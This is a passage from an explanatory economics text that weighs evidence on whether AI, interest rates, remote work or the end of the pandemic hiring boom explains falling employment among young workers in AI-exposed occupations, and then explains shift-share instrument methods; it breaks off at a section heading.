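The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which account for 34% of young workers in ADP but 22% in the survey. But the different mix of sectors explains little of the overall discrepancy. Weighting ADP's sector gaps by the survey's shares only reduces their average from about 13 points to 11. Most of the discrepancy arises within sectors, especially in education, health and public administration.

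Some of it may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, and counting respondents without weights roughly halves the positive gap in that sector, to 11.2 points. The overall gap among full-time employees then becomes −4.2 points, still less than a third the size of ADP's. Young people may also have moved into exposed jobs at hospitals, schools and public agencies when private firms stopped hiring them, and ADP would miss many of those moves.

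The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the participation rate, is more up to date but too small for this level of detail. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 Dallas Fed article by Atkinson and Yamco, uses wider groups and twelve-month averages to get larger samples. It sorts occupations by beta into three groups with about equal employment, and compares people aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55.

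Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of young workers' employment in the most exposed third of jobs fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, while the shares in other groups held steady or rose. Even if every lost job had led to unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The San Francisco Fed also lists their article on its website, but this listing should not count as a second result.

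Atkinson and Yamco agree with the payroll study that layoffs did not cause the decline. They traced it to fewer people moving straight into exposed jobs from outside the labour force. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used government administrative records and also found that hiring fell rapidly at the most AI-exposed firms.

Studies of unemployment disagree more. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Cleveland Fed, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work. But Atkinson and Yamco concluded that low job-finding rates among the unemployed did not explain the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs, and SIEPR found that unemployment had risen almost equally in the most and least exposed fifths. The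 survey records unemployed people's last occupation rather than the one they want, so a computer science graduate who has only waited tables counts as an unemployed waiter. For that reason, Atkinson and Yamco did not use unemployed people's occupations to measure their exposure to AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided the problem by comparing people by age and education. They used difference-in-differences and event studies to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Up to August 2026, recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to either group, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who takes a less exposed job is still employed. But the result suggests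 that the missing jobs in exposed occupations have not produced a large rise in graduate unemployment.

### The assumption behind a causal reading

The 19% is AI's effect only if AI did not affect the less exposed occupations, and if young employment in the exposed ones would have grown by the same 10% without AI. This assumes that junior accountants and customer service staff would have gained jobs at the same rate as warehouse workers and care aides. But an ageing population raises demand for care with or without AI, so some of the 10% may be growth that exposed occupations would not have had even without AI.

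Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not make that assumption. Their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." But the study's subtitle includes the phrase "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence", so the 19% is easy to cite as an effect of AI.

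The economists consider the results consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level jobs. They point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it is largest for young workers in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They are cautious mainly because differences already existed before ChatGPT, the pattern is weaker in national surveys, and the estimate roughly halves when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. A later Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), went further and concluded that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

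## Testing interest rates, remote work and other rival explanations

By June 2026, young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, but causes other than AI could explain the gap. Higher interest rates, a weaker market for graduates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also mainly affected office jobs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence that fits one but not another.

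### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (*Looking for the Ladder*, 2026) argue that the Federal Reserve, rather than AI, caused most of the slump in entry-level hiring. Both work for Google, which sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% of the least exposed workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

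They also argue that AI came too late to explain the fall in young software developers' and customer service workers' employment, almost half of which had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had let other companies build ChatGPT into their software only since March, and it did not launch a version with security guarantees for businesses until August. Employers might have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but there is some evidence against that. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

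A general slowdown in hiring can look like a loss of junior jobs in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers stop hiring for a year and lay nobody off. A year later the 22-year-olds are 23 and nobody has replaced them, so the 22-to-25 group has shrunk by 25%. The older groups are the same size because younger workers have aged into them.

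If the occupation in the same example instead permanently cut its hiring of 22-year-olds by 22%, the youngest group would be 19% smaller after three and a half years and would keep shrinking until four years had passed. A single lasting fall in hiring in 2022 could therefore explain why the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, which the payroll study's economists count as evidence against rates as the cause. The interest-rate explanation has more difficulty accounting for why hiring in exposed jobs would have stayed low after rates came down.

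If AI were replacing beginners, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen more than those for senior posts. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) also used Lightcast advertisements but found that the share open to people with three years' experience or less fell further in exposed occupations. The difference may come from how each study defined a junior post. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's classification, based on job titles and descriptions, while Lambert and Schindler used the years of experience the employer asked for. An employer who still advertises for a "junior analyst" but now wants four years' experience has cut a junior post only by the second definition.

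Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate unemployment risk, dividing the number of claimants in each broad occupation and state by the number of people employed there. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. The difference narrowed from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters since 2023. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate, exposure had no significant additional effect after ChatGPT's release. Without this adjustment, the apparent effect of ChatGPT was large and highly significant.

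This is good evidence that dating AI's effect from November 2022 can give the wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence about the payroll gap. Unemployment claims cover people who have lost a job, and the payroll gap came mostly from young people not being hired. The data also have only 22 broad occupations. Before 2022, interest rates were low and ChatGPT was not available. For most of the time since, rates have been high and ChatGPT has been available, so the regression has only a few months of data that can separate their effects.

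Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates on their payroll data using a measure by Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020) of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive than average, while construction, for example, was highly sensitive and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for this measure changed the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 points to 17.8. As they acknowledge, the test is weaker than this small change suggests. The measure reflects rate changes before 2020, which acted mostly through goods-producing industries, and it does not separate young workers from older ones. If higher rates in 2022 hurt hiring because investors stopped funding software companies, the measure could miss it. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to support their own case, because it found that rate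 changes hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. But it dates from 2020, so its "easily automated" tasks are not the ones a chatbot can do.

Tucker avoided this measure by estimating how employment in each industry responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to these changes. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about three percentage points, to monetary policy.

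Tucker also found that hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT came out, which she considers consistent with an effect of AI. But AI is hard to credit for such a sudden fall, because few firms were using it at the time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use payroll data, date the effect later. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they report that when they compared jobs within the same firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. If AI's effect began in 2024, something else caused the drop in hiring in late 2022. The 2024 date is uncertain, because the within-firm estimate has since fallen from about 16% to about 7% after changes to the data and the sample.

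### Sweden's seven months

Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used the interval to separate the two. They counted 4.6 million job advertisements by occupation and month and estimated this regression:

log of advertisements = occupation effect + month effect + b₁ (exposed, after April 2022) + b₂ (exposed, after November 2022) + error

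The occupation effect accounts for how many advertisements an occupation usually has, and the month effect accounts for whatever changes all occupations equally. The coefficient b₁ measures the extra change in advertisements for the most exposed quarter of occupations after rates had risen, and b₂ measures any further change after ChatGPT was released. The estimate of b₁ was −0.127, or about 12% fewer advertisements. The estimate of b₂ was −0.062, or about 6% fewer, and was not statistically significant.

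Most of the relative fall in advertisements therefore began before ChatGPT. The split between the two periods is less certain. Higher rates take time to affect hiring, so b₂ may include some of their effect. When Lodefalk and colleagues replaced their own exposure index with scores from Eloundou and colleagues, more of the decline fell in the ChatGPT period.

Employment records, by contrast, show that within the same employers, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs by the first half of 2025, while that of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3%. The gap was close to zero until 2024 and then grew quickly, which is also when the American within-firm estimates became significant. A rate rise in 2022 would not obviously open a gap inside the same firms two years later. The 5.5% is best compared with the American within-firm figure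 of 7%, since the 19% figure compares occupations across all firms.

In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) repeated the payroll study's main analyses on data covering Finland's whole population and found no systematic loss of young workers' jobs linked to AI exposure. They attribute the modest declines they did see to demographic change. Lodefalk and colleagues report that the Finnish result holds even under their own within-employer comparison.

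Most of the suspected causes affected both Finland and Sweden. ChatGPT became available in both at the same time, and the European Central Bank, which sets Finland's rates, began raising them in July 2022. So neither AI nor interest rates alone can explain why a gap opened in only one of the two countries. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finland's institutions and policies protected young workers. Lodefalk and colleagues note that Swedish employment law favours long-serving staff, so employers could make any cuts among the young. If so, AI's effect on young workers depends partly on labour law, and an estimate from one country may not apply to another.

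### Education

The payroll estimate is most sensitive to education. Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who had a college degree in 2017 reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 points to 9.1. The smaller estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of one.

With this control, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones that employ a similar share of graduates, for example accountants with civil engineers rather than with forklift drivers. Whether that improves the estimate depends on why graduate jobs did badly.

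Suppose disrupted schooling during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, so employers hired fewer of them. Graduate jobs also tend to be exposed to AI, so the 17.9 points would include the effect of the disruption. Education would be a confounder, and 9.1 points would be the better estimate.

But suppose AI is best at what colleges teach, such as the written rules and standard methods of accounting or law, and employers need fewer graduates as a result. An occupation's share of graduates would then reflect how much of its work AI can do. AI would be acting through education, so comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would remove part of its effect, and 17.9 would be the better estimate.

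Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The range covers only the uncertainty about education, so the true effect could still lie outside it because of remote work, interest rates or sampling error.

Splitting the occupations by education gives mixed evidence. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, which poor preparation at college can't easily explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure, which looks more like a problem for graduates in general. The comparison is limited because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%.

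Frank and colleagues also found signs of a broad problem for graduates. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, the classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes did, and the decline began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally.

One of their results shows how such data can mislead. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer for work than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. But the data end in December 2024, so they cover less time after graduation for these classes. When Frank and colleagues counted only first jobs that began within 12 months, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster than their classmates.

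They also tested whether AI had reduced the value of what colleges teach. They scored three million course syllabuses by how closely they matched tasks that AI can do. If it had, graduates of the more exposed courses should have done worse after ChatGPT. Those graduates found first jobs slightly faster, and in exposed occupations they earned slightly more. This is modest evidence against this explanation, since the effects are small, the most recent syllabuses date from 2017, and a machine-learning model estimated the salaries. The pay advantage of exposed first jobs shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT, as one would expect if AI were replacing some of the work.

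### Remote work

Remote work slows beginners' learning and makes them harder to supervise, so it could reduce junior hiring without affecting anyone else. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by the share of job ads offering remote or hybrid work, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. A study that includes only AI exposure may therefore attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

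They tested this with records of 243 million new hires in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They first related the share of new hires who were junior to AI exposure and remote work separately. They then put both into one regression, which compares occupations that have similar AI exposure but differ in remote work, and vice versa. The payroll economists later ran nearly the same regression on their own data.

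| Change in junior share of new hires, in points per standard deviation of exposure | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, online career profiles, 2023 to 2025 | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payrolls, 2025 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

Including remote work has nearly opposite effects in the two datasets. It removes most of AI's apparent effect in the career profiles, but in the payroll data AI's effect grows and the effect of remote work changes sign. Controlling for remote work in the main payroll comparison also makes little difference, reducing the gap from 17.9 points to 15.2.

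The datasets differ in ways that could matter. Career profiles over-represent office workers, and the payroll sample over-represents large firms. Lambert and Schindler classified hires as junior by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. A 35-year-old who takes an entry-level job in a new field is a junior hire in one dataset but not in the other.

The payroll replication's baseline is also a problem. The replication measures every year against 2019, but AI exposure already had a significant coefficient of −0.43 in 2018, years before ChatGPT. That is 40% as large as the 2025 coefficient. Either 2019 was an unusual year or the relationship varies a good deal for reasons unrelated to AI.

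Lambert and Schindler's result could also arise because remote work is measured better than AI exposure. When a regression includes two closely related variables, it tends to attribute the effect to the one with less measurement error. They tested this by simulating data in which AI had all the effect and remote work had none, then adding random noise to the AI scores. Even when the noise varied as much as the true exposure, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only 4.8% of runs. But the simulation covers only random noise. Jobs that people can do entirely from home consist of work on a computer, so the remote-work score may contain information about what AI can do that an AI score from 2023 misses.

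In a second test, Lambert and Schindler identified remote work from firms' job advertisements rather than from scores. They compared firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that had not, matching them on how exposed their occupations were to both AI and remote work. By 2023 to 2025, the junior share of hires and of advertisements had fallen by 1.0 to 1.3 points more at the firms that offered remote work. Remote work therefore predicts less junior hiring among firms with similar jobs. This doesn't rule out AI, because firms that went remote may also have adopted AI sooner, and Lambert and Schindler did not measure which firms did.

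Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, provide a cleaner test, because AI could have directly reduced hiring in them but remote work couldn't. In the payroll data, young workers in these jobs did worse than those in other jobs that people can't do from home. In Sweden, advertisements for exposed jobs that are hard to do from home fell by about a further 21% after ChatGPT, while those for exposed jobs that people can do from home did not change. Both results are evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation.

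Remote work and AI may also have acted together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks that AI could then take over. If he is right, no regression can divide the loss of junior jobs between the two causes.

### The pandemic boom and past recessions

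Employers hired unusually many people for jobs exposed to AI during the pandemic, so part of the later fall may only be a return to normal. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level.

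The pace of the fall fits the AI explanation less well. The relative position of exposed jobs fell by about 5.4 points a year from mid-2020 to November 2022 and by about 4.7 points a year from then until June 2026. If ChatGPT had started a new decline, the fall would probably have sped up after its release, and it didn't. AI could still have taken over as the cause just as the reversal ended, but it would be a coincidence for its effect to begin at that moment and be about the same size.

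The hiring boom was most obvious in technology, which the 2022 tax change on software development also affected. If either were the main cause of the gap, leaving out technology should shrink it substantially. Among firms present in the data since 2021, the gap is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. Both are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the test is weaker for over-hiring, which was not confined to technology.

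Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether similar gaps had opened in earlier downturns. They used government records from 21 states and a triple difference, which subtracts the gap among older workers from the gap among young ones. The figures are changes in the logarithm of employment from 2021–22 to the end of 2025. The figure for older workers in other industries is calculated from the others.

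| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24 | −0.143 | +0.082 | −0.225 |
| Ages 35 to 44 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.047 |
| Triple difference | | | −0.178 |

The same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and −0.193 for the 2008–09 recession, including the aftermath of each. Generative AI did not exist in either period, so a gap of this size is not by itself evidence of an AI effect. Such gaps seem to arise when employers cut hiring, because young workers depend on new openings and exposed industries cut back more.

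However, during the earlier gaps in 2001 and 2008–09, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment appears to have risen slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall. This pattern fits a cause that mainly affects beginners, such as AI or remote work, better than it fits a general downturn.

Meng and Chen also ran a placebo test by randomly reassigning the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector. About 12% of the reassignments produced a gap as extreme as the real one. Much of the gap may therefore come from some sectors doing badly rather than from industries' exposure to AI.

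### Finding a prediction on which the rivals differ

All the explanations above predict that young workers in exposed office jobs did badly after 2022, so another study showing this does little to distinguish between them. The useful studies test predictions on which the explanations differ.

| | AI replacing junior work | Interest rates | Remote work | End of the pandemic boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
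| When should the decline begin? | Once firms use AI, so 2023 or later | Spring 2022 | 2020 to 2022 | Mid-2020 |
| When should it end? | Not while AI keeps improving | After rates fall, with a delay | When firms learn to train people remotely or bring them back | At the pre-pandemic level |
| Do experienced workers in the same jobs lose out? | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Probably |
| Do exposed jobs that people can't do from home decline? | Yes | Possibly | No | Possibly |
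| Is the decline larger where people use AI to automate tasks? | Yes | No | No | No |

A test is more convincing when its result can't easily be explained away. Start dates are weak evidence because anyone can claim that a cause took effect after a delay. The row on jobs that people can't do from home is stronger evidence, because remote work has no obvious way of reducing the hiring of bank tellers.

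Some of the best tests are still to come. If firms that brought staff back to the office resumed hiring beginners while using as much AI as before, that would support remote work as the cause. If lower interest rates revived hiring of experienced staff but not beginners in jobs exposed to AI, that would count against interest rates as the cause.

### What a failed pre-trend test shows

Most of the evidence on young workers, including the American payroll data, fails the usual pre-trend test. Tucker found some evidence of shifts around the start of the pandemic, and Lodefalk and colleagues found significant pre-trends in every age group.

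A failed test shows that something other than AI was already moving the groups apart. AI could still have added to a decline under way, and the estimate of its effect could be too small or too large. In Sweden, young workers in exposed jobs were gaining on others before ChatGPT, so if that trend had continued, the true loss would be greater than 5.5%. In the US they were losing ground from mid-2020, so extending the trend removes the entire effect.

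Researchers can calculate how large a continuing pre-trend would have to be to eliminate the estimate, instead of testing whether one exists. Rambachan and Roth (2023) developed a formal way to do this, which Lodefalk and colleagues recommend for future work on their data. For the American gap, a trend of about five points a year would be enough, which is no more than the decline before ChatGPT. If that decline would have continued, it accounts for the whole estimate, but if it was only the end of a boom, the estimate is unaffected. Payroll records from before 2018 would help, because they could show whether exposed jobs were losing young workers in ordinary years.

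A test can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong start date for AI's effects. If AI began to affect hiring only in 2024, the decline in 2023 is a pre-trend too, and counting it as an effect of AI makes the estimate too large.

Passing the pre-trend test would not have settled the question either. The test can miss a real divergence when there are few observations, and it cannot detect a rival cause that begins at the same time as AI. If the Federal Reserve had waited until December 2022 to raise rates, the groups might have moved in parallel until ChatGPT's release, and the estimate would still have mixed the effects of AI and interest rates.

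## Using shift-share instruments

Most comparisons by exposure depend on a single date, ChatGPT's release, so anything else that changed around then can distort them. Economists who studied Chinese imports and industrial robots had more to work with, because imports and robots reached different industries at different rates, and each part of the country had its own mix of industries. A shift-share instrument combines these two facts into a predicted shock for each region:

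predicted shock = Σ (industry's share of the region's jobs × national shock to that industry)

The sum is over industries. Economists call the employment shares "shares" and the national shocks "shifts". In this invented example, the shock is the national rise in imports per worker.

| | Furniture | Machinery | Health care | Predicted shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rise in imports per worker | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 | |
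| Share of jobs in region A | 20% | 10% | 70% | $2,200 |
| Share of jobs in region B | 5% | 15% | 80% | $800 |

Region A's predicted shock is 0.20 × $10,000 + 0.10 × $2,000 = $2,200, which is $1,400 more than region B's. Suppose the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs then falls by 1.5 points in A and 0.8 points in B. The fall is 0.7 points larger in A, so each extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowers the share by an estimated 0.5 points. A real study estimates this effect by fitting a line through hundreds of regions.

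The predicted shock usually serves as an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Economists estimate how closely a region's actual exposure follows the predicted shock, then relate employment only to the part of exposure that the shock predicts.

### Imports from China

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties with strong commuting ties. They could not simply use American imports as the shock, because strong American demand for furniture, for example, raises both imports and furniture jobs at home, which hides some of the damage from foreign competition. They therefore built the instrument from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. They also used employment shares from ten years earlier, in case firms had already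 adjusted to expected competition.

"The China Syndrome" (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing by 0.6 percentage points. Without the instrument, the estimate was under 0.2 points. Correcting for demand accounts for about three quarters of the difference, and better measurement of local employment accounts for the rest.

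Imports from China per worker rose by $1,140 in the 1990s and by $1,839 from 2000 to 2007, which implies a loss of 1.8 percentage points, or 44% of the fall in manufacturing employment. But Autor and colleagues calculated that Chinese supply caused only 48% of the variation in imports, and counting only that part reduces the share explained to 21%. The 44% and 21% figures both assume that imports reduced manufacturing employment nationally, instead of only moving it between areas.

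The instrument doesn't remove the effect of a rise in demand shared by all rich countries. Autor and colleagues checked for this by leaving out industries where they suspected such a rise. Without computers the estimate rose to 0.68 points, and without steel, glass and cement it fell only to 0.57. They also ran a placebo test on 1970 to 1990 and found that the areas that would later face the most Chinese competition did not lose manufacturing jobs faster than others, which is evidence against a long-running decline as the real cause.

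AEI, a think tank, has argued that the effects are modest. In its example, a heavily exposed area loses about one in 22 manufacturing workers relative to an area with median exposure. AEI is disputing how much that loss matters, but later research, described below, has also produced smaller estimates.

### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used the same method for robots. The shares are the employment shares of 19 industries in 1970, before modern robots. The shifts are the growth in robots per thousand workers in those industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden from 1993 to 2007, adjusted for output growth. These countries were ahead of the US in robotics, so their robot use should reflect advances in the technology more than the troubles of particular American industries.

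One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 points and wages by 0.77%. About three quarters of the people who were no longer employed as a result had left the labour force, and the rest were unemployed. If AI has similar effects, it might reduce labour force participation more than it raises unemployment.

Robots also make goods cheaper and raise profits elsewhere in the country. Allowing for this reduces the estimated national effect to 0.2 points, or 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points. Abraham and Kearney's tally of the long decline in employment used that paper's figure of 5.6 jobs per robot. Using the published figure of 3.3 instead would cut the robots' contribution to that decline from 0.43 points to about a quarter of a point.

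Studies of other countries have found smaller or opposite effects. Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across countries and found that robots raised wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Dauth and colleagues (2021) used a shift-share measure for German regions and found that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Aghion and colleagues (2022) built an instrument from the machinery that French firms import and found that employment rose at firms that automated. The French result could be consistent with regional job losses, because a firm that automates may take customers from rivals that then cut jobs. The German result is harder to reconcile with the American estimates, and suggests that the effect of a technology depends on the country.

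### When the shares have to be unrelated to other trends

A shift-share instrument is useful only if it is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2025) explain in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* that researchers can justify this assumption by relying on either the shares or the shifts.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) showed that a shift-share estimate is a weighted average of estimates that each use one industry's share as the instrument. For example, the furniture estimate compares areas with many furniture workers to areas with few, before and after imports rose. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, so it needs the usual assumption that both kinds of area would have changed equally without the shock. The national shocks affect only the weight each industry gets.

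This assumption is hard to defend when the shares are ordinary employment shares, because a furniture town is exposed to everything that affects the furniture industry, including housing slumps. The import and robot studies use much the same shares to estimate the effects of two different causes, so the shares clearly measure exposure to more than one. Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "generic" and consider the assumption implausible for either study.

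Shares are more convincing when they measure a region's exposure to the cause under study and to little else. Mohnen (2024) used the age mix of people over 45 to predict how many in each area would retire. Where fewer retired, young workers had lower wages and more of them were in low-skilled jobs. An area's age mix could still be related to other local trends, but to far fewer of them than its mix of industries is.

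Anyone relying on the shares should find out which ones matter most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did this by calculating Rotemberg weights, which measure how much each share influences the estimate, and then checking whether the most important shares were related to earlier trends. In a study of immigration and wages across American cities, Mexico had half the weight among workers with a high school education. The share of Mexican immigrants in 1980 did not predict the wage gap between immigrants and natives in 1980 or 1990 but did in 2000, as it should if the comparison is valid. Among college-educated workers, the Philippines had the most weight, and its share predicted the gap in all three years, so those cities probably differed in some other way. Researchers can also compare the estimates from the separate shares, which should be similar if all the shares are valid and the effect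 is the same everywhere.

In the robot study, car manufacturing has between 50% and 90% of the weight, and the share of jobs in that industry explains 67% of the variation in exposure between areas. The study therefore largely compares car-making areas with the rest of the country, and another shock to car towns after 1990 could distort its results. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this and test it by separating exposure from the car industry from exposure in other industries. An extra robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 points when it came from the car industry and by 0.37 when it came from other industries, a difference well within the margin of error. Employment in the most exposed areas also followed the same path as elsewhere from 1970 to 1990.

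### When the shocks have to be as good as random

Suppose a government gave subsidies to hundreds of industries by lottery. Some regions would specialise in industries that were doing badly anyway, but those industries would be no more likely than others to win a subsidy. A region's average subsidy would therefore also be random, whatever its mix of industries. *Quasiexperimental Shift-Share Research Designs* shows that the design can work even when the shares are related to other trends, as long as the shocks are as good as random.

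There must also be many shocks. If there are only a few, the industries with large shocks may differ from the rest by chance. A useful measure is the effective number of shocks, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared average shares. Ten industries with 10% of jobs each give an effective number of 10. If one industry has 91% of the jobs and nine have 1% each, the effective number is 1.2.

Researchers can check whether the shocks are random by testing whether the industries with large shocks already differed from the others. Borusyak and colleagues found that growth in Chinese imports was unrelated to an industry's earlier wages, skills or investment in computers. This approach is much more convincing in their study, which covers 397 manufacturing industries, than in the robot study, which covers only 19 and is dominated by one of them.

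Shift-share instruments need an extra control when only some industries can receive a shock. In the invented example, 30% of jobs in region A are in manufacturing, against 20% in region B. Region A would usually have the larger predicted shock even if a lottery determined how much imports rose in each manufacturing industry, and it would also suffer more from any other cause of factory closures. Researchers can fix this by controlling, separately for each period, for the share of each region's jobs that are in manufacturing, measured in the same year as the industry shares. Autor and colleagues controlled for manufacturing, but measured it ten years later than their industry shares. With the corrected control, Borusyak and colleagues found smaller effects of Chinese imports, especially on total employment.

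### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart have the same predicted import shock. They also share every unmeasured shock to the furniture industry, so they provide less information than two unrelated towns. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this, so they make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) showed how serious the problem can be by assigning randomly generated shocks to American industries. They calculated the predicted shock for each commuting zone and tested whether it was related to real changes in local employment and wages. Invented shocks cannot affect real jobs, so at the 5% level, about 5% of trials should show a statistically significant effect. With commonly used standard errors, up to 55% did.

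One solution is to convert the regional data into a regression with one observation per industry. This gives exactly the same estimate, but its standard errors reflect the number of independent shocks. Allowing for correlation between areas in the same state, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do in their main results, only partly solves the problem, because areas in different states can depend on the same industry. Detroit in Michigan and Lorain in Ohio are both among the ten areas most exposed to robots, and a bad year for the car industry hurts both.

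Ordinary standard errors are acceptable if the researcher relies on the shares rather than the shocks, but then the shares have to be convincingly exogenous. It is a warning sign when a study uses employment shares, argues that its shocks are random, and reports only ordinary standard errors.

### One release is one shock

OpenAI made ChatGPT available to the whole country on the same day. The national shock is therefore a single number, and occupations differ only in how exposed they are to it. The formula becomes:

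predicted shock = size of the AI shock × Σ (occupation's share of the region's jobs × its exposure score)

The sum is the region's average exposure to AI, scaled by the size of the AI shock, which is the same everywhere. A region with average exposure of 0.45 therefore has a predicted shock 1.5 times that of a region with 0.30, however large the AI shock is. The regional study is then a difference-in-differences by exposure, with regions in place of occupations, and it depends entirely on the shares. Those shares aren't specific to AI either, because a region with many office workers is also exposed to remote work and to the effect of interest rates on office hiring.

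Comparing regions has one advantage over comparing occupations. A graduate who moves from exposed to unexposed work counts twice in a comparison of occupations, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. Her region's employment doesn't change, so a regional study would correctly find no net job loss. However, regions also affect one another, as when a company in New York uses AI to replace a call centre in Ohio.

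Exposure scores differ across hundreds of occupations, but a researcher can treat each score as a separate shock only if the scores are as good as random. They are far from random, since exposed jobs pay more and are easier to do from home. A researcher could control for the average pay and remote work of each region's occupations, but other differences would remain. Occupations in the same family also tend to have similar scores, so the effective number of shocks is probably closer to the number of families than to the number of occupations.

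### Results for AI so far

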